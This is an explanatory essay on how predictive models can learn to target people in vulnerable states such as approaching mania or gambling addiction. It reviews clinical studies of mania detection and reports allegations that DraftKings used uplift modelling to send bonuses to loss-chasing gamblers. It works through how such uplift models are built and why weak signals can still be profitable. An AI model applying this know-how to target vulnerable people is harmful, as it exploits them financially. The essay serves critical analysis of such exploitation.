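# Predictive models that learn to exploit psychological vulnerability, and how to find the signals they use

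## The question and the terms it needs

Predictive models use records of other people's behavior to estimate what a person will do next. Shops, airlines, betting firms and advertising platforms use these models to choose whom to approach and what to offer them. One worry is that the models may learn to select people in a vulnerable psychological state, such as an addiction or an episode of mental illness, even though nobody wrote a rule to do this and no column in the data names the condition.

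The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2017), in the TED talk *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, illustrated the worry with a company that wants to sell plane tickets to Las Vegas. In the past, she said, its marketers would have guessed that likely buyers were men between 25 and 35, people with high credit limits, or retired couples. A machine-learning system instead analyzes whatever data the company can obtain about earlier buyers and scores new people by how closely they resemble those buyers. Tufekci then asked what would happen if the tickets were easier to sell to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase, a period of raised mood and energy in which people tend to overspend and gamble compulsively. The system could select those people without its makers knowing.

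Tufekci said that after she once gave this example to a group of computer scientists, one of them, troubled, told her that what she had described was why he could not publish a result of his own. He had tried to detect the onset of mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared. It had worked very well, but he had no idea which signals the program was using.

The story is second-hand. Tufekci gave no name, dataset or accuracy figure, and without a paper nobody can check the result. It is also weaker evidence for the Las Vegas case than it seems, because the researcher was looking for mania and presumably had examples of people who had become manic, while the ticket seller has only sales records. For the Las Vegas case to be real, a coming episode must leave traces in the data (the next section covers clinical studies relevant to this), and a model trained on sales must pick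 up those traces without anyone identifying them. Whether a model would do so depends on how training works.

### How a predictor learns from past behaviour

The seller starts with a table in which each row is a past visitor to its website. The columns hold the hour of the visit, the pages viewed, and last month's spending. Another column holds a 1 if the visitor bought a ticket and a 0 if not. That column is the *training target*, the quantity that developers train a model to predict or increase. In other businesses, the target might be net revenue or user approval.

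The developers then choose a loss, a number that measures how bad a wrong guess is. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives least squares as a simple example. The loss for one person is the squared gap between the model's score r(x) and the actual outcome y, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to minimize the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past visitors. With unlimited data, the best possible score would be r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people with those recorded characteristics. The company sends its offer to everyone whose score exceeds some threshold.

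An invented example shows how training can pick up a pattern nobody asked for. Of 1,000 past visitors, 100 were unusually active at night. Twenty of those 100 bought a ticket, as did 36 of the other 900. A model that gives everyone the same score, 5.6%, has a total squared error of 52.9. A model that gives the night-active visitors 20% and everyone else 4% has a total of 50.6. Training therefore moves towards the model with two scores. It would do so whether the 100 were nurses coming off a late shift or people sleeping three hours a night because an episode was coming on, since the calculation doesn't include the reason for the purchase. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes how a system can exploit a vulnerability automatically once the person's condition becomes entangled with the quantity the system optimises.

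A model may not keep every pattern that lowers its error. The number of possible combinations of characteristics grows exponentially with the number of columns, so any real table leaves most combinations empty, and a pattern that only a handful of people show may be indistinguishable from noise. If twenty customers in a million were approaching mania, a sales model could ignore them with almost no increase in error. Strümke and colleagues also cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information to them. A model can therefore use signs of approaching mania only if the table contains them, directly or through correlations. A high score identifies a likely buyer, but that person might have bought without the offer. The change in the likelihood of buying that the offer itself causes, called its uplift, is a separate quantity.

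A *feature* is a property of the data that the model uses. It may be an input column, such as the hour of the visit, or a pattern the model learned during training, such as late hours combined with longer messages and spending that has doubled since last week. Developers can overlook a learned pattern largely because it has no column of its own in the data.

### Why deleting a column does not delete the information

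Suppose the table did contain a column for a bipolar diagnosis, and the developers, meaning well, removed it. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and it has a poor record. *Classification* uses browsing histories to explain why it fails. When it was written, visiting Pinterest from the United States was slightly correlated with being female. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many weak clues that together are much stronger evidence.

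Combining many weak measurements can quickly make a classifier more accurate. For example, suppose two groups of equal size are compared on measurements that each follow a bell curve, and the group averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. With one measurement, the best classifier names the right group 54% of the time. With a hundred independent measurements, it is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred, about 98%, because the separation between the groups grows with the square root of the number of measurements. Real browsing signals overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice.

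After retraining, a model that used the deleted column will tend to learn an essentially equivalent rule from the same information in the remaining columns. The textbook's other example is a fictitious start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so the model relies on ancestry even though nobody mentioned it. Removing a few genetic markers would not help, because the information is spread across the genome.

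How much of a protected attribute can be recovered from the other columns after its own is deleted varies widely between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the rest of the data. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.68 for race in an employment dataset, 0.69 for race in the Compas data on reoffending, 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset, 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status in an income dataset, and 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays. Deleting the column thus protects a little in some datasets and hardly at all in others. Ceccon and colleagues could reduce the leak by repeatedly removing the column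 most correlated with the attribute and retraining, until the classifier did no better than chance. That is a much larger change than deleting one column, and the removed columns may also be useful for legitimate predictions.

These measurements concern recorded attributes that are mostly stable. An approaching manic episode is neither recorded nor stable, and Strümke and colleagues note that researchers have found passing mental states harder to recognise from digital traces than lasting traits, so the figures do not transfer to mania. An auditor can test for a leak of sex or age because the true values are available for comparison, but a ticket seller has no mania data to delete or to use in such a test.

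A *proxy signal* is a measurable pattern that stands in for something the model was never given, as night-time activity might stand in for a coming episode. "Proxy" has several competing meanings in the literature on discrimination, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares within one causal framework. Ceccon and colleagues use it for features that correlate with a protected attribute. A proxy signal for a psychological state also works by correlation, but the state need not be legally protected.

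### What counts as exploiting a vulnerable state

A *vulnerable state* is a lasting or passing condition, such as mania, addiction or loneliness, in which a person is easier to lead into choices that harm them. Strümke and colleagues define a person as vulnerable if permanent or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly difficult to choose autonomously and to act with full awareness of the consequences. This definition covers an anxiety disorder and may also cover a single anxious evening. They also tie vulnerability to context, so a characteristic that matters in one setting may not matter in another. Low impulse control matters for in-game purchases, sadness for compensatory shopping, and the increased risk-taking of bipolar disorder for online gambling.

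The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interpret the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, take exploitation to mean objectively making use of such vulnerabilities in a way that harms the people concerned or others. The word "objectively" puts the focus on what a system does, regardless of what its makers intended.

Ordinary persuasion also uses people's weaknesses. Tufekci gives the example of sweets beside the supermarket till, which shops place at a child's eye level so that children will whine for them. But every customer passes the same sweets and can see them. The Commission excludes "lawful persuasion" from the prohibition. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system probably counts as lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed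 consent and complies with the relevant law.

Strümke and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify. A platform trained to maximise engagement shows each user more of what that user already watches. This is harmless for a person who likes taco recipes, but a depressed user may linger on videos about hopelessness, be shown more of them, and become more depressed while spending longer on the platform. The platform follows the same procedure in both cases, and the user picks every video. One possible test is whether the platform would still show the same videos if the depression lifted and the person's tastes stayed the same. If it would not, the selection depends on the depression. But depression changes people's tastes, and some people find sad films a comfort, so the test will not always give an answer. Strümke and colleagues concede that the line between persuasion and manipulation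 is difficult to draw.

Price discrimination means offering customers different prices or terms according to what each will accept. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report about an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 groups by income, location, shopping habits and similar traits. The bank Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each person, and on what terms. One group might accept an expensive card far more often than the rest. If its members value the card's benefits and can afford the fee, the bank is practising price discrimination. If they accept because they are behind on the rent and too frightened to compare offers, the bank is exploiting their distress, even though a model trained to predict acceptance would have the same training target, 1, and give the same score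 in both cases.

Dwork and colleagues had a different harm in mind, the illegal steering of minority groups towards worse credit. Discrimination in this sense concerns what *Classification* calls socially salient categories, such as race or sex, that have been the basis for unjustified adverse treatment in the past. Vulnerable states occur across most of these categories, so a model could send offers to men and women at equal rates and still concentrate them on people nearing an episode. Victims of discrimination are also typically denied a loan, whereas people who are exploited in this way are offered one.

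The Commission treats an algorithm as exploitative if it aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in dire financial straits. It does not automatically treat a system as exploitative if biased training data causes it to inadvertently disadvantage poor people most. A model trained only on who accepted past loans falls between these examples. Nobody chose poor people as its audience, but it may rely heavily on postcodes. The guidelines appear to count selection by a closely correlated proxy as specific targeting. A provider also counts as exploiting people if it is aware that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that they are likely to suffer significant harm, but takes no appropriate corrective measures.

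### Three kinds of ignorance

"The developers did not know" can describe three quite different situations.

*Ignorance of use* means that the developers do not know that the model uses the pattern. Tufekci's ticket seller is in this position, and the researcher in her anecdote was too. He had chosen mania as the target for his program to predict, but he could not tell which patterns in the posts produced the prediction. Dwork and colleagues observed in 2011 that redundant encodings of an attribute "need not be explicitly known or recognized as such" to have a discriminatory effect.

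In *ignorance of meaning*, the developers can see the pattern but don't know what it indicates. They might find that scores rise when a customer's activity begins an hour later each night, which could be due to a new baby, a changed shift or the start of a manic episode. They can't work out which from the model alone, so they need clinicians' knowledge or records of what happened to the customers afterwards.

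With *ignorance of harm*, they know what the pattern means but not whom it hurts. A betting firm may know that a feature tracks impulsive late-night play but not which of the players it selects can afford their losses. To find out, the firm would need data on debts, diagnoses or distress, which it may not hold and perhaps should not. Strümke and colleagues consider datasets that label people as vulnerable too risky to create, even for catching exploitative models, and suggest synthetic data as a possible alternative.

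Removing one kind of ignorance does not remove the others, and people can tackle them in any order. For example, an outsider can expose the harm by counting the customers who fall into debt, without revealing the pattern behind it.

A rule that depends on what a provider knows also gives the provider a reason not to look for harm. The European Commission guidelines weaken that reason somewhat, because they also include an objective test of whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. How much a seller of Las Vegas tickets should foresee depends on whether an approaching manic episode leaves any trace in the kind of data the seller holds.

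## Could a model detect a coming manic episode?

A manic episode is a period of at least a week in which a person has an abnormally high or irritable mood and far more energy than usual. Hypomania is a milder state that lasts at least four days. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, lists seven further symptoms, including a reduced need for sleep, unusual talkativeness and a surge of goal-directed activity. Another is excessive involvement in activities that are likely to end badly, such as buying sprees and foolish investments. A diagnosis requires three of the seven symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable, so a person can be manic without overspending.

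People often fail to notice that they are manic. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than a quarter of patients recognised that they had ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, while over 80% recognised their past depressive episodes. Someone who sees an advertisement for Las Vegas in the first days of an episode may therefore not realise that anything is wrong.

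### Signs that leave a digital trace

Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, reviewed 57 studies that used phones, wristbands and similar devices to track the moods of people with bipolar disorder. During mania and hypomania, people tended to sleep less and earlier, move more but less regularly, and communicate more. In some studies they sent more text messages and made longer calls. Evidence on travel was mixed. One team found that phones switched between cell towers more often as manic symptoms rose, but another, which studied 13 patients, found the reverse.

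For the Las Vegas example, though, the traces have to appear before the episode, and only nine of the 57 studies examined that period. In one of them, Ludwig and colleagues found that step count, time spent sitting still and distance travelled changed in the one or two weeks before an episode. Of the phone-call measures, only missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls differed before mania, and in a second analysis no measure of communication distinguished manic weeks from stable ones. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder*, another review, describes an algorithm by Jakobsen and colleagues that looked for stretches in which a person's movements stopped resembling those of the surrounding days. It detected such a change roughly 16 days before hypomania.

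### Forecasts from sleep and activity

The best accuracy figure for mania comes from Lim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately predicting mood episodes in mood disorder patients*. They followed 168 South Korean patients aged 18 to 35, 111 with bipolar disorder and the rest with major depression. Fitbit wristbands recorded each patient's sleep for an average of 267 days.

The team used these records to compute ten daily measures of sleep, such as the time spent awake during the night, and two of the body clock. To estimate the body clock measures, they assumed that a person sees 250 lux of light when awake and none when asleep. They fed this light pattern into a mathematical model of the body's 24-hour rhythm to find when the simulated body temperature was lowest. Subtracting seven hours gives an estimate of when melatonin begins to rise in the evening, the standard marker of the clock's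 phase. For each of the 12 measures, the predictive model received the patient's average, the spread around it, and the day's deviation from it, which makes 36 features, all derived only from the times the patient fell asleep and woke up.

XGBoost, a method that adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, then estimated whether the patient would be in an episode the next day. The AUC was 0.98 for mania, 0.95 for hypomania and 0.80 for depression. The most important feature was the day's shift in the body clock. The estimated risk of mania rose when the clock ran earlier than the patient's norm, and the estimated risk of depression rose when it ran later.

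The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a dataset with 21 manic episodes, which took up 0.63% of the recorded days. Lim and colleagues trained the model on a 60-day stretch from each patient, with half the days in an episode where possible, and tested it on later days from the same patients. The test also doesn't seem to separate the day before an episode from its tenth day, when the person's sleep is already disturbed and prediction is much easier.

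Medication complicates the result further. Doctors usually changed a patient's drugs when mania began, and those drugs can themselves shift the body clock. The team could check that the model still worked for depression in patients whose treatment had stayed the same, but they couldn't do this for mania because only one manic episode came without a change of medication.

*Prediction of impending mood episode recurrence using real-time digital phenotypes* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.957 for predicting manic episodes in the next three days from wearable and smartphone data. But its 495 patients came from the same Korean cohort, so the two results are not independent. According to Kutcher and colleagues, Kim and colleagues from this group also tried to predict episodes a week ahead, but only for depression. The AUC was between 0.565 and 0.581, barely better than guessing. Mania may differ, but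 the drop suggests that some of the success at one to three days comes from detecting episodes that have already begun.

A Canadian team provides more independent evidence. In *Day-to-day variability in sleep and activity* (2025), Ortiz and colleagues followed 164 people with bipolar disorder for a median of 495 days. Participants wore Oura rings, which record sleep and movement, and rated their own symptoms each week. Fifty had at least one hypomanic episode by these ratings. The earliest sign was a sudden change in how much the stages of sleep varied within a night. It caught 94% of episodes (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alarm in 80% of episode-free periods (its specificity). Kutcher and colleagues give a median warning time of three days.

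The same team's newer analysis, by Halabi and colleagues, is larger but does not forecast anything. It includes 178 patients, 43 of whom had a total of 133 symptomatic intervals. The model used sleep and activity data from the same seven days that the symptom questionnaire covered, so it detected current symptoms, as the researchers stress. It performed well, with an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%. The validation was stricter than in the Korean study because each participant's data was used only for training or only for testing.

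One of its findings is that sleep and activity became more regular from day to day during symptomatic intervals, whereas Ortiz and colleagues had used spikes in variability to find the onset. The two analyses measure variability differently, but the signs of an approaching episode may also differ from those of a present one. A doctor who wants to prevent an episode needs to recognise it before it starts, but someone selling plane tickets could benefit just as much from recognising it on the third day, and perhaps more.

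None of the research teams in the review by Kutcher and colleagues had tested its predictive model on an outside dataset, and 34 of the 57 studies had 50 participants or fewer. A high AUC can also mislead. In one study in the review, Wu and colleagues used data from 24 patients and reached an AUC of 0.88 for manic episodes but an F1 score of only 0.25. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of episodes caught, and it is low if either is low. When episodes are rare, a model can give most manic days higher risk scores than most ordinary days and still raise mostly false alarms.

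### Typing, posts and bank records

Few online sellers have their customers' sleep records. Technology companies are more likely to hold data on typing, social media posts and purchases, but there is much less evidence that these data can forecast a manic episode.

BiAffect, a project of the University of Illinois, replaces a phone's keyboard with a similar-looking one that records the timing of keystrokes, the use of the backspace key and the movement of the phone. In *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata*, Zulueta and colleagues studied 19 people with bipolar disorders over eight weeks and found that more severe manic symptoms were associated with less use of the backspace key. *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, which covers 128 adults, instead reports higher mania ratings in the group that used the key most than in the group that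 used it least. Both results concern present symptoms. Stange and colleagues found that unstable typing speed predicted later symptoms of depression but not of mania.

People who aren't patients at a clinic will install such a keyboard. *Smartphone accelerometer data as a proxy for clinical data* uses about three months of data from each of 291 people who had downloaded BiAffect from Apple's app store. Large studies of typing are therefore possible, but they would still need reliable records of when people became manic.

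The computer scientist in Tufekci's anecdote used social media posts. *I tweet, therefore I am*, a systematic review, found only three studies of social media use in bipolar disorder. One linked manic symptoms to greater use of Facebook, and none of the three forecast an episode. *Natural Language Processing Methods and Bipolar Disorder* reports that Reddit users who said they had bipolar disorder used "I" and "me" more often than other users. That difference might help a model guess who has the diagnosis, but not when an episode is coming.

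The closest published result to the anecdote concerns psychosis. *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* describes changes in patients' Facebook activity in the month before they went into hospital with a relapse. A classifier built for each patient reached a specificity of 71%, so it raised false alarms in 29% of the periods without a relapse. Facebook activity can therefore change before a psychiatric crisis, but this result is far from a program that detects mania well.

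Researchers have barely started using bank data to predict manic episodes. *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health* presents a case study of one person with bipolar disorder and describes how hard it was to obtain and process the records. *Money and mental health*, a review of research on finances and mental health, found only five studies that examined financial behaviour, including gambling and online shopping. It also cites evidence that people with bipolar disorder buy more during manic and hypomanic episodes. Of the possible signs, this is the one a shop can see most easily, because it already has the purchase records, but the extra spending may appear only once the episode is under way.

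### Why a weak signal can still be profitable

As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2,000 are about to become manic. After seeing an advertisement, 5% of these 2,000 buy the product, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. A pattern in the data appears in 60% of the 2,000 and in 2% of the others.

The pattern flags 21,160 people, of whom 1,200 are about to become manic. That is fewer than 6%, too few for the flag to serve as a diagnosis. But those 1,200 people make 60 purchases, while the other 19,960 make about 20. The pre-manic users therefore account for about 75% of the group's purchases, and the whole group buys at a rate of 0.38%, about 3.4 times the average of 0.11%.

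Now suppose that showing the advertisement costs 20 cents per person and each sale brings in $100. Advertising to all million users loses about $90,000, while advertising only to the flagged group makes about $3,800. Without the 1,200 pre-manic people, advertising to that group would lose about $2,000. The profit therefore depends on people who are about to become ill, yet an employee who looked through the list of flagged users would see mostly healthy people.

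A doctor and a seller can judge the same signal so differently because a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment or worry at a clinic, but costs an advertiser 20 cents. The seller also needs much less warning. Lim and colleagues list predicting only one day ahead as a limitation, since it leaves little time to prepare for an episode, but a website can show an advertisement within seconds.

But 2,000 is too high for any one week. The 111 bipolar patients in the Korean study had 60 manic or hypomanic episodes over an average follow-up of 587 days, or roughly one per patient every three years. If 1% of the million users have bipolar disorder and have episodes at the same rate, about 65 of them will enter an episode in a given week, and around 480 more will already be in one. Training on sales doesn't reward a model for distinguishing the two groups, so a fairer number for the seller is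 perhaps 550. The table repeats the calculation with these numbers and keeps the other assumptions.

| Users in or near an episode | Users flagged | Their share of flagged users | Their share of the flagged group's purchases | Flagged group's buying rate compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21,160 | 5.7% | 75% | 3.4 times |
| 550 (present and coming episodes) | 20,319 | 1.6% | 45% | 1.7 times |
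| 65 (coming episodes only) | 20,038 | 0.2% | 9% | 1.1 times |

The signal would still be useful with 550 people, but with 65 it is nearly worthless to a company of this size, and a model might not even learn it in training. The flagged group would make about 22 purchases, compared with 20 expected at the average rate, and a difference that small often arises by chance. On a platform with 100 million users, the same pattern would produce about 2,190 purchases against an expected 2,010, a gap of about four standard deviations. Very large companies could therefore detect a pattern that small ones would miss, even if it raises sales to the flagged group by only about a tenth.

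The result also depends on how strongly people near an episode respond to the advertisement. If 1% of the original 2,000 bought instead of 5%, the flagged group would buy at about 1.5 times the average rate, not 3.4. The clinical studies didn't measure responses to advertising, so they don't provide the true figure.

### How far the objections reach

The small samples are a good reason to distrust the accuracy figures, especially the 0.98. The evidence that episodes leave traces is stronger, because research groups in several countries have found the changes in sleep and activity, and these match the symptoms psychiatrists use to define mania. A large seller would also have far more data than any clinic, though it would lack diagnoses.

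The choice of participants is a more serious problem for the Las Vegas example. The people in these studies knew their diagnosis and agreed to monitoring, and most were taking medication. The Canadian participants received 180 Canadian dollars for completing the first year. The Korean study's analysis excluded 256 of the 425 patients who joined its wearable part because they had fewer than 30 days of complete sleep records. Kutcher and colleagues suggest that erratic use of a device might itself be a sign of mania. If so, these exclusions could remove informative cases. Halabi and colleagues found fewer gaps in activity data during symptomatic intervals than during stable periods, so the effect may not be large.

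More importantly, the forecasting studies mostly compare ill days with well days in the same group of patients. A seller's model would have to pick those people out of a public that includes night nurses, parents of newborns and travellers with jet lag. The 2% false-positive rate in the invented example is not based on a study. If the pattern appeared in 10% of other users, the flagged group in the original example would buy at only about 1.4 times the average rate. The seller would also have to use rougher data, such as the hours when someone uses a website, instead of sleep measured at the wrist.

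There is also no public evidence that an advertising system has ever selected people who were about to become manic. The clinical studies can't provide it because they examined patients and devices, not advertisers. We therefore can't treat the Las Vegas case as something that has happened. But we also can't infer much from the lack of evidence about whether it could happen unnoticed, because a direct test would have to match a company's records of whom it targeted with medical records of when those people fell ill, and outside researchers rarely have access to either.

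## DraftKings: a model that scores gamblers by their response to bonuses

DraftKings, based in Boston, runs one of the largest online sports-betting and casino businesses in the United States. It records almost everything needed to tell whether its marketing finds vulnerable people, unlike the seller of Las Vegas tickets. Its records show who received an offer, what they lost afterwards, and who later asked to be barred from gambling. On 19 September 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation into how the company decides who gets its bonuses. According to The Western Journal's *Insiders Say Sports Gambling Giant Specifically Targets Bettors*, the newspaper drew on interviews with more than 40 former employees, internal memos, presentations and Slack messages, and betting records from experiments on customers.

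The central allegation is that DraftKings trained a model to find customers who would lose more money if they received a bonus, and then sent those customers bonuses. The company denies that it targets people because of their losses, and no court or regulator has made a finding against it.

### The casino model

In mid-2023, DraftKings asked a young data analyst, Jayden Butts, to test a new machine-learning tool for its online casino. The tool was meant to show which customers' bonuses paid for themselves. CzechCrunch's *AI pomáhá sázkovému kolosu vytipovat problémové gamblery* reports that the company gives away about $3 billion a year in free bets and other promotions, against gross revenue of about $8.7 billion, and that internal documents indicate it had not known which of these bonuses were profitable. Butts told the *Times* that the main question was whether a customer would bring in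 more money than the company gave them. If so, he said, the company would "open the floodgates".

Data scientists had trained the model on historical records. Each week, it used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", the economists' term for how strongly demand responds to a change in price. The company labelled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives, according to passages of the *Times* article in Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026). The inputs included how often a customer bet, their account balance and their losses, according to El Diario NY's *DraftKings usó IA para identificar a los apostadores que más perdían* (2026). The company tested the system on about 5,000 casino players, then gradually extended it. According to a 2023 research memo, revenue from online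 slot machines was the most elastic.

Six former employees said that DraftKings later refined similar methods for sports betting. An executive told investors that data science had raised margins on promotion-driven sports bets by 13% in 2025. That figure covers the company's data work in general, so we can't tell from it how much this kind of score contributed. The $3 billion is the total for all promotions, although El Diario NY's headline suggests that it all went to the biggest losers.

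Press accounts describe the score in two different ways. El Diario NY writes that the model estimated how much more a customer would bet after receiving an incentive, while CzechCrunch writes that it looked for people with the highest chance of losing money after an offer. Someone who loses $200 every week, with or without a bonus, is very likely to lose money after an offer, even though the offer doesn't change their betting. The name "elasticity" and the question Butts described both suggest that the model estimated the change in betting. If so, DraftKings was doing what statisticians call uplift modelling, although the company has not published its formula.

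### How uplift modelling works

The ticket seller's model estimated an average outcome, E[Y | X = x]. An uplift model estimates the difference that an offer makes to that average:

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, offer] − E[Y | X = x, no offer]

Here Y could be the amount a customer loses to the company in the week after the offer. The company makes money on a bonus if τ(x) is larger than what the bonus costs.

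A customer can't both receive and not receive a bonus in the same week, so nobody can observe an individual's uplift. Developers usually deal with this by choosing at random which customers get the bonus, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. They can then train one model on the customers who received the bonus and another on those who didn't, score each new customer with both, and subtract the second score from the first to estimate that customer's uplift.

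They can also do it with a single model. Suppose half the customers, chosen at random, receive the bonus. The developers replace each customer's loss, Y, with 2Y if the customer received the bonus and −2Y if not. Among people with the same characteristics x, half contribute twice the average loss with the bonus and half contribute minus twice the average loss without it, so the average of the new column is τ(x). The developers then train the model to minimise squared error on that column, as the ticket seller did with its column of purchases. The model therefore learns to estimate how much extra money the bonus will induce a person to lose.

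The estimates are noisy because gambling losses vary a great deal from week to week. Suppose that losses among similar players have a standard deviation of $500. If 5,000 players are split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups' average losses has a standard error of about $14. In a subgroup of 100 players, with 50 on each side, the standard error rises to $100, which is small enough to detect an effect of $350 but not one of $5. A test of this size is therefore much better at finding people who respond strongly than at measuring the mild responses of everybody else.

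Learning from historical offers is riskier. If staff used to send bonuses to people who were already on a betting spree, those customers will have lost more afterward than customers who got none, even if the bonuses had no effect. The model would then count losses from the spree as an effect of the bonus. Developers can compare customers with similar records, but they can't adjust for reasons that staff didn't record. This may be why DraftKings had Butts take a model trained on past data and test it on real customers. It is not public whether the company chose at random who got offers in that test.

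In an invented example of what the ranking does, a company considers sending a $25 bonus to each of three customers and, for simplicity, counts the full $25 as a cost.

| Customer | Weekly loss without the bonus | Weekly loss with it | Uplift | Net return to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual player | $20 | $22 | $2 | −$23 |
| Regular | $200 | $205 | $5 | −$20 |
| Loss-chaser | $50 | $400 | $350 | +$325 |

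The loss-chaser is trying to cut down and manages it most weeks, but once he starts gambling he can't stop, and he raises his stakes to win back what he has lost. He is the only one of the three who would make the company money if it sent him the bonus. The model can pick him out without any label for addiction in the data, because people like him have left a recognisable pattern in earlier records, such as several deposits in one night, each larger than the last, followed by a fortnight with little or no gambling.

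Ranking by ordinary losses would have put the regular first. Uplift modelling moves the bonuses from people who lose steadily to people whose losses a bonus can sharply increase. Ranking by true elasticity, the percentage change in losses, would also put the loss-chaser first (700%), but would put the casual player (10%) ahead of the regular (2.5%).

But I assumed that the gambler in the example was chasing losses. A gambler with accounts at three betting companies who moves his usual $400 of play to whichever is offering a bonus that week would produce the same two numbers. DraftKings would see his losses rise from $50 to $400, while his total losses stayed the same. Someone who can easily afford the losses and simply enjoys free bets could also score highly. The calculation shows how a model could single out people with a gambling problem, but not how many of the high scorers have one.

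The model's ranking of gamblers also depends on the period over which the company measures losses. If the loss-chaser loses $400 this week and closes his account in March, a model trained on weekly losses still ranks him first, while one trained on five years of losses might rank him last. Fortune (2021) reported that Whyte, a campaigner on problem gambling, thought British operators were far ahead of American ones in treating addiction as a long-term threat to profits. He also said that safer systems could reduce a company's revenue in the short run. DraftKings calculated its score weekly, but the period over which it measured the effect of a bonus isn't known.

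### What DraftKings denies

DraftKings called the investigation's premise false. It said in a statement that its promotions go "toward customers who demonstrate sustained, engaged use of our platform", and are not directed on the basis of losses. ProPublica's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* quotes Paul Liberman, a co-founder of the company and its president of operations, telling Louisiana regulators in October: "We do not use artificial intelligence to target losing gamblers by any means."

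Liberman's stated reason was that the company can tell from financial records whether a customer is winning or losing, but since many customers lose over time, knowing that someone is losing would not make that person a useful target. ReadWrite's *DraftKings Louisiana Sports-Betting Extension*, which reports the argument, notes that this is the company's position, not a finding by the regulators.

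This is quite a good argument about past losses, since all three customers in the example above are losing money and the one who loses most is not worth a bonus. But the allegation, as Butts put it, concerns the losses that a bonus would add. A company could rank customers by added losses and still say truthfully that it doesn't choose them because they are losing. "Sustained, engaged use" doesn't rule this out either, since a person with a gambling addiction may use the platform in a very sustained and engaged way. If DraftKings means that it has never ranked customers by the money a bonus would bring in, then it and its former employees disagree about a plain fact, and the memos and the model's code could settle it.

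Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gaming officer, made a different defence. According to Defector, she told the *Times* that these tools are no different from those that other companies use to attract customers, and that DraftKings relies on people who bet within their means and for fun. *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026) agrees that this type of targeting is common but draws the opposite conclusion. Its publisher, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban all advertising based on people's behaviour. Kalani is probably right about the technique, since an airline could use the same formula to decide who gets a discount. But the airline's customer gets a flight for the extra money, while a gambler who responds to a bonus may spend another evening trying to win back lost rent money.

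### The safeguards that two analysts asked for

Butts said that, by purely financial logic, the best investment would be a problem gambler. Two other analysts who worked on promotional models feared that the models would pick out the most vulnerable customers, and each separately asked for protections. The Western Journal reports that the company told them another division would handle the problem, while Defector reports that they were told not to put any protections in place. Both accounts can be true, and either way the marketing model would have no limit of its own.

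Leaving addiction to specialists makes some sense, because marketing analysts aren't trained to recognise it. But the specialist division has about 50 of DraftKings' 5,000 employees, and CzechCrunch says its system reacts to visible problems and relies on customers to recognise their own. If the division intervenes only after someone has shown clear signs of harm, the marketing model can send them offers until then.

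By these accounts, some staff at DraftKings foresaw the danger and told others, whereas nobody at the company in the Las Vegas example suspects anything. Still, nobody at DraftKings seems to have counted how many high scorers were in trouble, although the company could have learned more about this from records it already held.

As a crude safeguard, the company could have withheld bonuses from anyone whose deposits had risen sharply after losses, whatever their score. This would have denied free bets to some customers who weren't at risk, and it would have cost the company money on the customers from whom the model predicted the best returns.

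### The harm model that DraftKings shelved

In mid-2024, a DraftKings data scientist, Nestor Hernandez, began to build a model to predict which customers would get into difficulty. It used the same kind of betting data as the marketing systems, including deposits, withdrawals and attempts to win back losses. Hernandez said it might be possible to see trouble coming days or weeks ahead and act on it. He left in November 2024 for personal reasons, and another data scientist, Jake Shannin, continued the work.

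Shannin's team concluded that even simple rules gave "a better-than-guessing sense" of whether a customer would eventually need an intervention. In early 2025, the team prepared to present the model to company officials, including Kalani, but DraftKings cancelled the meeting on the day it was scheduled. According to two former employees, the company also shelved two other attempts to build such a model.

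Kalani described this as a "collective decision". She said the company had judged that the predictive approach "wasn't evidence-based" and that its existing system was a "better methodology". That system includes limits that customers can set on their own deposits, playing time and stakes. In an interview with MNAPG, a Minnesota group that works on problem gambling, the company said that more than 5.6 million customers had visited its Responsible Gaming Center since 2024. Visitors don't necessarily set a limit, though, and customers who don't believe they have a problem are the least likely to do so.

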